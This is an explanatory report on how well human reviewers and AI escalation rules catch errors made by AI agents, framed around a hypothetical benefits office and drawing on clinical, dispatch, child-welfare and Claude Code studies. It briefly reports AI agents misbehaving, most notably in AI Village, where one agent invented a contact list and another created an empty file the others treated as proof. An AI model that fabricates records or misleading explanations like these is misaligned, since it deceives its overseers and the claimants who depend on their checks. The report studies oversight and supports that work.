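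To test whether clinicians become desensitised to reminders, Ancker and colleagues tracked how 46 clinicians responded to six new ones. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

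The 30% figure compares clinicians with one another, so it doesn't prove that one more reminder makes a given clinician less responsive. Clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for how many conditions their patients had. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more of their reminders, the opposite of what we would expect from overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as having patients who take many medicines. If so, unmeasured factors may have contributed to the main result as well.

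The study suggests that in a benefits office, the number of flags on each claim could matter more than the number of claims. It also suggests a problem with claimants whose wages vary, who might trigger the same income flag every month. When clinicians in the study overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its later appearances for the same patient. A reviewer with the same habit would probably dismiss the flag in the one month when it was right. The study had no data on time pressure, so it doesn't show how attentive reviewers would be with three minutes for each claim.

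### Fatigue or good judgment

Clinicians override an alert when they carry on despite it. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2006 review in which van der Sijs and colleagues put override rates for drug safety alerts between 49% and 96%. These rates don't prove fatigue, although many people treat them as proof. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and many overrides are correct because the clinician has information about the patient that the software lacks.

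*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a more recent review, includes raised override rates in its definition of alert fatigue, so even an attentive pharmacist who correctly dismisses a series of useless warnings would meet it. The review describes a study by Slight and colleagues in British hospitals, where nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The review acknowledges that the study can't establish the cause, because it looked at a single point in time and relied partly on self-reports.

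The invented service shows why the override rate is a poor guide to whether staff are attentive. At the low threshold, the agents escalate 1,160 claims a week, of which 180 are problem cases. Two teams could each approve the agents' decision on 980 of these claims and change it on 180, so that both dismiss 84% of the escalations. If one team changes exactly the 180 that need it, it catches every problem case. If the other picks claims at random, it changes about 28 of the problem cases and lets the other 152 through.

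Someone has to examine the dismissed cases to tell the teams apart. Ancker and colleagues describe a study by Miller and colleagues in which experts reviewed how staff had handled warnings about the blood-thinning drug warfarin. The only factor associated with *inappropriate* overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of overload than any override rate, because it concerns mistakes rather than all overrides.

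Ancker and colleagues also cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Removing alerts that deserve to be overridden would have lowered the rate even if the pharmacists had treated every remaining alert exactly as before, so the drop alone is not evidence that their attention recovered.

Some staff ignore alerts because they find them useless, not because they are tired. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said the record system's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them and therefore felt no fatigue. A break might help a tired reviewer, but it is no remedy when reviewers have concluded, perhaps correctly, that the flags are worthless.

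None of this rules out alert fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear, and classed the effects as mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. The negative effects include interruptions and extra work, so the figure of 30 doesn't measure how often staff missed emergencies. But staff in some of the studies ignored alarms, and some wards switched them off.

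### When almost nothing is wrong

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic study of complacency. Across its two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. When they had three tasks, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for others.

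People became complacent about automation when they had other tasks to do. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability.

This matters for benefits reviewers because they have other work to do. An agency might give them a queue of escalated claims and also make them responsible for noticing problems in the agents' work as a whole. The agents' performance would probably vary little from day to day, and the queue would keep reviewers busy all day. The experiment suggests that they would monitor the agents less well under these conditions. However, a flight simulation differs greatly from casework, and a brief malfunction is easier to miss than an error in a file.

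Experience may do little to keep staff attentive. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Reminding staff to be vigilant after they miss an error is therefore unlikely to help much.

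Research on visual search shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn.

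The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how they inspect less of each image before deciding that it's clear. Eye-tracking studies suggest that radiologists never looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed.

This may carry over to casework better than the flight simulation does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A claim file also stays open until the reviewer closes it. But reading a payslip involves comparing facts, not just spotting a shape, so the laboratory percentages may not apply.

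How rare problem cases are depends on which claims a person reads. In the invented service, the shares are:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Problem cases among escalated claims | 15.5% | 55% |
| Problem cases among settled claims | 0.2% | 0.8% |

A reviewer who works only on escalated claims is therefore looking for something more common than the targets in the 1% condition, especially at the high threshold. Rare targets are a problem for the auditor who reads settled claims to find out what the agents miss. Her task resembles breast screening in North America, where radiologists find three or four cancers in every 1,000 women.

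If the auditor missed problem cases, the agency would overestimate its agents' catch rate. At the high threshold, the agents escalate 120 problem cases and miss 80, a catch rate of 60%. If the auditor read every settled claim but overlooked 30% of those 80 cases, she would find 56, and the agency would calculate a catch rate of 68%.

### Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen

Two older studies looked at public servants doing their normal work with algorithms that were sometimes wrong. Neither involved AI agents or large language models. Staff in both studies handled every call themselves, so the studies are more about assistance than oversight by exception.

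*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial run in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. A machine-learning model analysed emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that someone's heart had stopped. When the model identified a suspected cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert or hid it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor at once.

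The model flagged 5,242 of the calls in the trial as suspected cardiac arrests. The main analysis covered the 654 that met the trial's conditions and were real cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

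None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. On average, they took about 20 seconds longer than the model to recognise an arrest, so acting on its alerts immediately would have saved time.

Distrust seems a more likely explanation than alert fatigue. Although 82% of the alerts in that group were false, there were only 2,581 in 16 months, or about five a day across the entire dispatch centre. The tool also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes, so a dispatcher who saw an alert had little to check it against except the conversation she was already having. Blomberg and colleagues wish they had given dispatchers more training on the model.

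The trial also had limited ability to detect a benefit. Its designers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. An improvement of even a few points would be worth having because fewer cardiac arrests would go unrecognised. The alerts didn't transform the dispatchers' performance, and they may have helped a little or not at all.

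Following every alert would not clearly have been better either. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that it would have led to 54 more recognised cardiac arrests and 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 extra responses for each arrest. Many people would accept that trade-off, but a dispatcher who hesitates over an alert that is wrong four times in five is exercising judgment, even if she is sometimes mistaken.

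The trial and the invented service are similar in precision. About 18% of the model's alerts were correct, and 15.5% of escalations at the low threshold are problem cases. But five reviewers at that threshold would also receive around 230 escalations every working day, and the trial can't show how poor precision and high volume together affect people.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

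The Allegheny study, which Green cites as evidence that staff can override errors, is more encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined what happened when a technical fault gave child-welfare staff the wrong risk scores. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a score from 1 to 20 that an algorithm calculated from government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, a screener needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate.

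The county later discovered that some of the data used to calculate the scores had been wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the decisions screeners made until December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 calls, including calls from a period before the tool was in use.

Screeners used the tool, and the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. But they didn't follow it blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

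Screeners were less good at resisting scores that were too high. When the tool displayed a warning to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, they investigated 66% of cases overall and 57% of those where the warning was a mistake. Some of that 57% may have deserved investigation for other reasons, since the score was only one part of the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of Maryland judges who received mistaken sentencing recommendations. The judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences and tended to discount those that were too harsh. Staff may catch errors more readily in one direction than in the other, so an agency should test its reviewers on both wrongful refusals and wrongful awards.

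In the Allegheny study, a score counts as "wrong" only if it differs from the one the algorithm would have produced from correct data. Most of the errors were small. The screeners had heard the call, and the correct records were still available in the county's database, so they could have reached a sensible decision without realising that the score was faulty. The result is reassuring about people who have their own information, but it is much weaker evidence about people who depend on the system for their facts.

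De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves point to that access, and note that the screeners had learned to do the job without a score. Later screeners might lack that experience, a loss of skill that Bainbridge also worried about. The researchers also wonder whether displaying the data behind each score would have helped. Screeners might have noticed the fault, or they might have trusted the neat summary and stopped looking at the original records.

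Benefits reviewers could also be more prone to automation bias than the child-welfare screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues read earlier research as showing that this bias appears mostly in diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle establish the right answer now. People are more inclined to distrust algorithms that make forecasts of human behaviour, which are known to be uncertain. Child-welfare screening is largely forecasting, but benefits reviewers deal with questions of fact, such as whether a man's income fell in May, so they may be readier to assume that the software is right.

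### People who approve an AI agent's actions

The most recent evidence comes from Claude Code, an AI tool that writes and runs software for its user. When its maker, Anthropic, collected two sets of data on how people supervise it, the tool asked for permission before each action by default.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used an agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

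Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The data don't show whether oversight got better or worse, because they don't include how many harmful actions people let through. Interruptions are a weak substitute for that count. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, as classified by Claude, the model that powers the tool. People who no longer approve each step also have more occasion to interrupt, since the agent doesn't stop to ask them.

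The other data set tests vigilance directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. In each session, an obviously dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests.

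Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. The decline over the session looks like fatigue, but it may partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous request appeared at a random point, and testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

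Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its own automated check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that human review is weak. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and people working on real projects might have been more careful.

Anthropic's figures from real use show that people approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but nearly all the requests may be harmless, in which case approving nearly all of them is correct. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is a better clue to their attention. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another, but the contrast suggests that they engage more when the choice is more substantial.

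According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off permission requests or told the tool to stop asking about commands of a certain kind. This resembles the hospital wards that disabled their alarms. A benefits officer probably couldn't turn off escalations, but a busy office would find it hard to resist a button that approved 20 claims at once.

### What carries over to a benefits reviewer

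A caseworker with a queue of rent claims resembles the Allegheny screeners if she has time to read the original documents and can form her own view, but she is more like Anthropic's testers if she receives a summary, a recommended award and an "approve" button. An agency could put her in either position without changing the agents or the threshold.

Time pressure would make her situation more like the testers'. With 15 minutes for each claim, she would handle 24 a day. With three minutes, as in the office with two reviewers and a low threshold, she would reach her fiftieth claim after about two and a half hours. There is no reason to think that the number 50 matters in the same way for claims as for coding requests, but a reviewer with three minutes will surely rely more on the agents' summary, however attentive she is.

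An agent's summary of a case can itself make staff less likely to notice errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also cite evidence that people take fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. An agent's account of a rent claim would probably be fluent and full of references to payslips, even when it had used the wrong ones.

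The caseworker has some advantages over the testers. She knows from the escalation that something may be wrong with a claim, while the testers had no hint that one request differed from the others. Her decisions also affect someone's home, and she may have to defend them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which being accountable to others reduced automation bias. On balance, a catch rate as low as 13.6% seems unlikely for reviewers who open escalated claims and have reasonable time to read them. But the evidence doesn't establish a rate of 80% either. The dispatchers' 93% doesn't support it, because they recognised nearly as many arrests without any alert.

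A reviewer is likely to be most attentive to whatever the flag mentions. Suppose that at the high threshold, the flag identifies the real problem in 90 of the 120 problem cases and mentions something harmless in the other 30. If reviewers caught 90% of the problems that were correctly flagged and 40% of the others, they would stop 93 cases, or 78%. A manager would see a catch rate close to the 80% assumed above. But reviewers would catch the problems in the 30 wrongly flagged cases less than half as often as those in the rest, and a test that used only correctly flagged errors would not reveal this difference.

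## Whether agents escalate the right cases

Reviewers never see the problem cases that the agents settle, however attentive they are, and the agency can't tell from the queue how many there are. At the high threshold in the invented service, reviewers open 218 cases a week and find 120 problem cases, while the agents miss another 80. If the agents missed 800 instead, their catch rate would fall from 60% to 13%, but reviewers would still find 120 problem cases and precision would still be 55%. A queue with few false alarms may mean that the agents choose well, or that they escalate only the most obvious cases.

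To find out whether agents escalate the right cases, someone has to check the cases they settle without escalating. Researchers have done this for synthetic payments, readings from patients at home and facts taken from medical papers, but apparently not yet for benefit claims.

### Two escalations in 60 cases

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) provides an extreme example, using a synthetic dataset of mobile-money payments. A conventional classifier gave each payment a fraud score from 0 to 1. An AI agent then investigated 60 payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. For each, it could look up the payment, the score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' other transactions, and similar past cases. It had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

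The agent never chose to escalate. It was right about 39 of the 60 payments, whereas treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud would have been right about 43. Sharma therefore added a rule that escalated a case if the agent contradicted the classifier and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated two cases, and the agent was wrong about both, so precision was 100%. But the agent was also wrong about 19 of the 58 cases that the system settled automatically, so the rule caught only 2 of its 21 errors, or just under 10%.

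These numbers are too small to support a general estimate. Sharma also devised the rule after seeing the agent's mistakes on the same 60 cases, so the rule might do worse on new ones. The cases were deliberately hard, and the study ran one fairly old model, Llama 3.3 70B, once, so an agency shouldn't expect a third of its settled cases to be wrong. But the study shows that an agent can escalate only cases that need review and still miss many others that need it.

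A looser rule would have helped only a little. The agent contradicted the classifier eight times and was wrong six times, so escalating all eight cases would have caught six of its 21 errors. In the other 15, the agent and the classifier agreed on the wrong answer. Sharma notes that everything the agent could look up came from the same classifier and data, so it had no independent evidence. An agent that checks a rent award using only the eligibility agent's own record would have the same problem.

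The agent's explanations did not help in spotting its errors. In one escalated case, it called the classifier's score the strongest evidence and noted that the recipient had received money from nine senders. It then cleared the payment because the payment was more similar to the closest legitimate example than to the closest fraudulent one. It made the same argument in all eight disagreements, and the argument read coherently each time.

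### Asking for help

The simplest design would let each agent ask for help when it is unsure, but the fraud agent's record suggests that offering the option isn't enough. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, including agents that withheld information or didn't ask for clarification.

Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as ordinary text, without a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had fixed fields, the blanks would make the booking agent stop and ask. A rent service could likewise require the date of the latest income figure. Such fields would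 work without an estimate of the agent's confidence, but they would catch only gaps that the designers had foreseen.

Stated confidence is a weaker basis for escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models often overestimated their own accuracy, and Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the models' common faults. Scores from conventional classifiers can mislead too. In Sharma's test data, 103,165 payments had scores between 0.2 and 0.8. If the scores were probabilities, at least a fifth of these payments would have been fraudulent, but only 184 were, or fewer than one in 500. The scores were probably too high because the classifier's training gave extra weight to fraud to compensate for its rarity. Such scores can still rank payments usefully, but an agency that used them as probabilities in the cost rule would escalate far too many cases.

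One agent could instead check another's work. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, discuss "AI judges", models that grade another system's output. An agent that decides whether to escalate a claim does much the same job. They point out that a judge can't refer a failure it doesn't recognise. They cite an evaluation of a system that advises on children's care, in which judges had to pass or fail each answer. The judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

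Omissions seem especially hard to detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of eight judge designs on clinical notes. The judges were good at noticing added or altered facts, but little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Telling them to check for completeness didn't help. Detection partly recovered only when the judge checked every fact in the transcript against the note. The error in the rent claim is also an omission, so an agent that only asks whether the file looks complete would probably miss it. An agent that checks the award for each fact on the man's form has a better chance of catching it.

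The wording of a judge's instructions also affects the share of suspected errors it confirms. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the instructions raised that share from 9.3% to 79.0%. An agency that rewords a prompt should therefore measure the catch rate again, even if the threshold stays the same.

### Too urgent or not urgent enough

An agent that makes mistakes can still be useful if it mostly errs towards escalating. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested Sentinel, an agent that assesses blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home. Sentinel runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and can look up each patient's diagnoses, medicines and history. It rates each reading as an emergency, urgent, one to monitor or not an issue. Six clinicians also rated 500 past readings, three to each reading, and at least two of the three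 agreed on 467.

Sentinel rated 105 of these readings (22.5%) as more urgent than the clinicians' majority did and 38 (8.1%) as less urgent. Staff have to act within a day only on urgent readings and emergencies, and many of these differences wouldn't move a reading into or out of that group. By that standard, Sentinel raised 52 false alarms and missed 12 of the 104 readings that needed action within a day. Patients whose readings were missed would have waited up to two weeks for a review or had none.

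Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with two simpler systems on the same readings. One used fixed medical cut-offs, and the other looked for readings that were unusual for the patient.

| | Sentinel | Fixed cut-offs | Unusual for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings escalated | 144 | 250 | 41 |
| False alarms | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Missed cases | 12 | 2 | 85 |
| Precision | 64% | 41% | 46% |
| Catch rate | 88% | 98% | 18% |

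Sentinel is clearly better than the system that looks for unusual readings, which treated chronically abnormal values as normal. Whether it is better than fixed cut-offs depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The cut-offs catch ten more readings that need action but raise 96 more false alarms. They would be the better choice if one missed reading did more harm than about ten false alarms, as long as staff could keep up with the alerts. Kim and colleagues think that missed emergencies do irreversible harm, while extra alerts are manageable if staff have the capacity to handle them.

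That condition would be harder to meet in the invented benefits office, where 2% of cases need action, compared with about 22% of the patient readings. An agent with Sentinel's error rates would find 177 of the week's 200 problem cases but also raise about 1,400 false alarms. The share of escalations that needed action would fall from 64% to 11%, and the office would need 13 reviewers.

Everyone who wrote the study has a commercial interest in the result. They all list an affiliation with AnsibleHealth, the company that developed Sentinel and paid for the study. They include its founder and chief executive, as well as the six clinicians whose ratings set the standard. Those clinicians didn't see Sentinel's ratings, which limits the scope for bias.

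A follow-up check was more favourable to Sentinel. Two physicians re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had overrated most and concluded that none was a true overreaction. But they could see Sentinel's reasoning, and they didn't re-examine the 38 readings that it had underrated.

The clinicians are an uncertain standard, because any two of them gave the same rating only 60% of the time. When Kim et al. compared each clinician with two others, the clinicians caught 70% of the readings that needed action and Sentinel caught 91%. However, the clinicians worked from prepared summaries and typically spent less than half a minute on each reading. For many claims, a benefits agency could use wage records as a more reliable standard.

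### What changes with five agents

Sentinel is a single agent. In a system with several agents, warnings can get lost or false alarms can add up, depending on how the agents are connected. If a warning must pass through five agents and each relays it 95% of the time, 77% of warnings arrive ($0.95^5$). If any of the five can escalate a case directly and each independently flags 2% of sound cases by mistake, 9.6% of sound cases go to staff ($1-0.98^5$). In the invented service, that would be about 940 false alarms a week, compared with 196 from one agent.

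Both sums assume that the agents' errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely. This is doubtful if the agents run on the same model or read the same documents. The table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, in which all five agents make the same mistakes. The last row assumes that each agent alone would notice 60% of problem cases.

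| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that get through all five agents | 77% | 95% |
| Sound cases that at least one agent flags | 9.6% | 2% |
| Problem cases that at least one agent flags | 99% | 60% |

Shared errors improve the first two figures, but they remove the main reason for using five agents. Real systems probably fall between fully independent and fully shared errors. Suppose that 20% of problem cases contain an error that none of the agents can detect, and that each agent independently notices 75% of the rest. Each agent still catches 60% of all problem cases. Together the five catch 80%, compared with 99% if their errors were independent, and a sixth agent would add almost nothing.

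An agency can look for signs that its agents miss the same problem cases without knowing how many it has missed. Reviewers learn which escalations were false alarms, so they can count how often several agents wrongly flagged the same case. If five agents each raise 196 false alarms a week but only 250 different cases are involved, their mistakes overlap heavily, and they may well be missing the same problem cases too.

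### Escalating disagreements

If agents do make different mistakes, their disagreements can show which cases a person should check. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that extracts 133 facts from each paper in a set on cancer trials. One agent reads the entire paper, including the page images, while another searches the text. The system queues an item for a person if the two agents' answers differ, or if a separate check can't confirm the final answer on the page it cites.

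The queue contained 15.6% of the items and 40% of the errors, and 27% of the items in it were wrong. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 15.6% of the errors, so the queue was about two and a half times as good at finding them, but 60% of the errors were still outside it. The figures imply that about 10.5% of all items were wrong, compared with about 7.5% of those outside the queue, so items outside the queue were only slightly more reliable than average.

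Many of the remaining errors were items that both agents had left blank. When Ahuja and colleagues added these to the review queue, estimated accuracy after review rose from 95.2% to 98.0%, but a person would have had to check 63% of all the items. A benefits service might have the same problem if two agents both overlooked a payslip, because their blank results would look the same as agreement that there was nothing to find.

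Both accuracy figures assume that reviewers correct every error in the cases they open, which is optimistic. A language model did the scoring, using reference answers from clinicians. All the agents ran on the same model, so any independence between them came mainly from their different ways of reading the paper. An agency could copy this by having one agent work from the claimant's original documents and another from the extracted record.

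Running the same agent several times probably reveals less. In a separate test on 100 readings, Sentinel gave 83 of them the same rating in all five runs. But in the main study its rating matched the clinicians' majority only 69% of the time, so it likely repeated many of its errors.

Different models share errors too. In an extreme case from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two Llama models, one based on the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the one in three expected by chance. *scaling sameness*, a post by Gradient Institute, the organisation behind Reid and colleagues' report, compares such agents to a single agent "wearing different labels" and recommends testing their corroboration before trusting it. An agency could do this by giving two agents the same claims with known errors and counting the errors both miss.

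A test on legal questions is closer to benefits work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine in ten of those that the majority got wrong. A service that escalated a case whenever any model dissented would therefore have caught most of the majority's errors. It would also have escalated every question on which a weak model dissented from a correct majority, which could be a large share. For an agency that can handle the extra reviews, escalating cases when models disagree seems more useful than settling them by majority vote.

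### False consensus

Useful disagreements can disappear if the agents discuss a case before the system compares their answers. Reid and colleagues use the term "false consensus" for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. Shared training is one cause, and conformity is another. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and the models then tend to agree with other agents too. An agent that noticed the rent claimant's lower income might drop the point after two others approved the award. The final answers would match, so a rule based on disagreement wouldn't escalate the claim.

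Reid and colleagues give an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. The others treated the file as proof that the list existed, and the group spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the mistake. In a benefits pipeline, an empty record called "income check" could mislead later agents in the same way.

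The most practical remedy is to have agents answer before they see one another's work, and to base escalation on those first answers. EviSearch does part of this by having a third agent extract the facts itself before it sees the other two agents' answers and settles on a final one. Reid and colleagues also suggest varying the order in which agents contribute and recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. Software could then use that record to reject an income check that had no payslip to support it.

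### Reasoning scattered across handoffs

Sometimes no single agent or log contains all the evidence that a case needs review. Reid and colleagues call this "oversight illegibility". In the rent claim, the cut in hours is in one agent's log and the old income figure is in another's, so a rule applied to one agent's output at a time wouldn't escalate the claim.

Reid and colleagues recommend that every handoff include a human-readable summary of the task, sender, receiver and relevant context. They also want logs to show what each agent inferred from the information it received. They propose these records mainly to help people, but an agency could also use them to improve escalation. For example, software could compare the date of the change in hours with the date of the income figure and escalate the claim if the income figure was older. Because agents' explanations can be misleading, the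 records should include the underlying facts as well as the explanations.

To check whether the records are good enough, Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of completed cases and asking them to reconstruct what happened and where someone could have intervened. They also suggest testing the whole system by corrupting a message between agents or supplying contradictory results. A benefits agency could remove the new income figure from 100 test claims at the first handoff and count how many the system escalates. This would show how well the system handles faults the agency has thought of.

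### Sampling the cases that agents settle

An agency needs to review a random sample of settled cases to find faults it hasn't thought of. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this for AI judges, and also recommend sampling cases where the judge and a clinician agreed, since both may be wrong. In an example they constructed to show how overall agreement can mislead, five of 100 clinical notes are unsafe. The judge passes all five and fails five safe notes, so it agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones.

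Sampling takes a lot of work when missed cases are rare. At the high threshold, the invented service has 80 missed cases among 9,782 settled ones. A random sample of 300 would contain two or three on average, and about one sample in 12 would contain none. If the agency found none, it could say with 95% confidence only that it was missing fewer than about 100 a week. At 15 minutes per case, the sample would take 75 hours, more than the 54.5 hours that reviewers spend on the whole queue. The agency could spread the work over several weeks if its caseload and agents stayed much the same.

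Auditors should decide each sampled case before they see the agents' answer, because that answer could sway them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Blind review can still miss errors. An auditor who reads only the file won't find income that a SNAP household never disclosed, and one who applied Robodebt's averaging rule would have confirmed the debts it produced.

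## Whether escalated cases are reached in time

Correctly escalating a tenant's claim does little for her if a reviewer opens it after she has lost her home. Her wait depends on how many cases arrive and how many reviewers there are, and it rises faster than the workload as reviewers near capacity. A reviewer who keeps up easily at 80% of her capacity can be days behind at 98%.

### Why delay rises so steeply

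Take one reviewer who can handle 120 cases a week, working 30 hours at an average of 15 minutes a case. If $\lambda$ cases arrive each week, the simplest queue model gives the average time from a case's arrival to its completion as

$$W = \frac{1}{120 - \lambda}\ \text{weeks}.$$

The denominator is the reviewer's spare capacity. In the same model, the share of cases that take longer than $t$ weeks is $e^{-(120-\lambda)t}$. A six-hour working day is a fifth of her week, so the last column below uses $t = 0.2$.

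| Cases arriving each week | Capacity in use | Average time to completion | Cases that take longer than one working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 80% | 1.25 hours | 1% |
| 114 | 95% | 5 hours | 30% |
| 118 | 98% | 15 hours | 67% |

These are working hours, so 15 hours is two and a half days. From the top row to the bottom, the workload rises by 23% and the delay becomes twelve times as long.

This happens because cases arrive unevenly. On a quiet morning the reviewer runs out of work, and she can't save the idle time for a busy afternoon. Suppose a bad day leaves her 12 cases behind. If 96 cases arrive in a normal week, she has room for 24 more and catches up in half a week. With 114 arriving she needs about two weeks, and with 118 about six, and she will probably have another bad day before then.

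The model assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, and that many reviews are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival and always works at the same speed, that nobody withdraws a claim, and that conditions have been stable long enough for the averages to settle. Most of these assumptions fail in real offices. Agents that work overnight might deliver a batch at nine in the morning, which would lengthen delays. More uniform review times would shorten them. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the average time at 114 cases a week would fall from 5 hours to about 2.6. The reviewer could also hurry, but she would then probably catch fewer problems.

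Large teams can run closer to full capacity than one person can without long delays. At the low threshold in the invented service, ten reviewers receive 1,160 cases a week and can handle 1,200, so they are 97% busy. If each had a separate queue of 116 cases a week, the average case would take 7.5 hours. If they shared one queue, it would take about 55 minutes, because a case would wait only when all ten were busy. An agency loses part of this advantage if it reserves some claims for specialists.

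### Five reviewers and 1,160 cases

The formula works only while fewer cases arrive than staff can handle. At the low threshold, 1,160 cases arrive each week and five reviewers handle 600, so the backlog grows by 560 a week. After ten weeks the queue holds 5,600 cases, and a claimant who joins the end of it will wait more than nine weeks.

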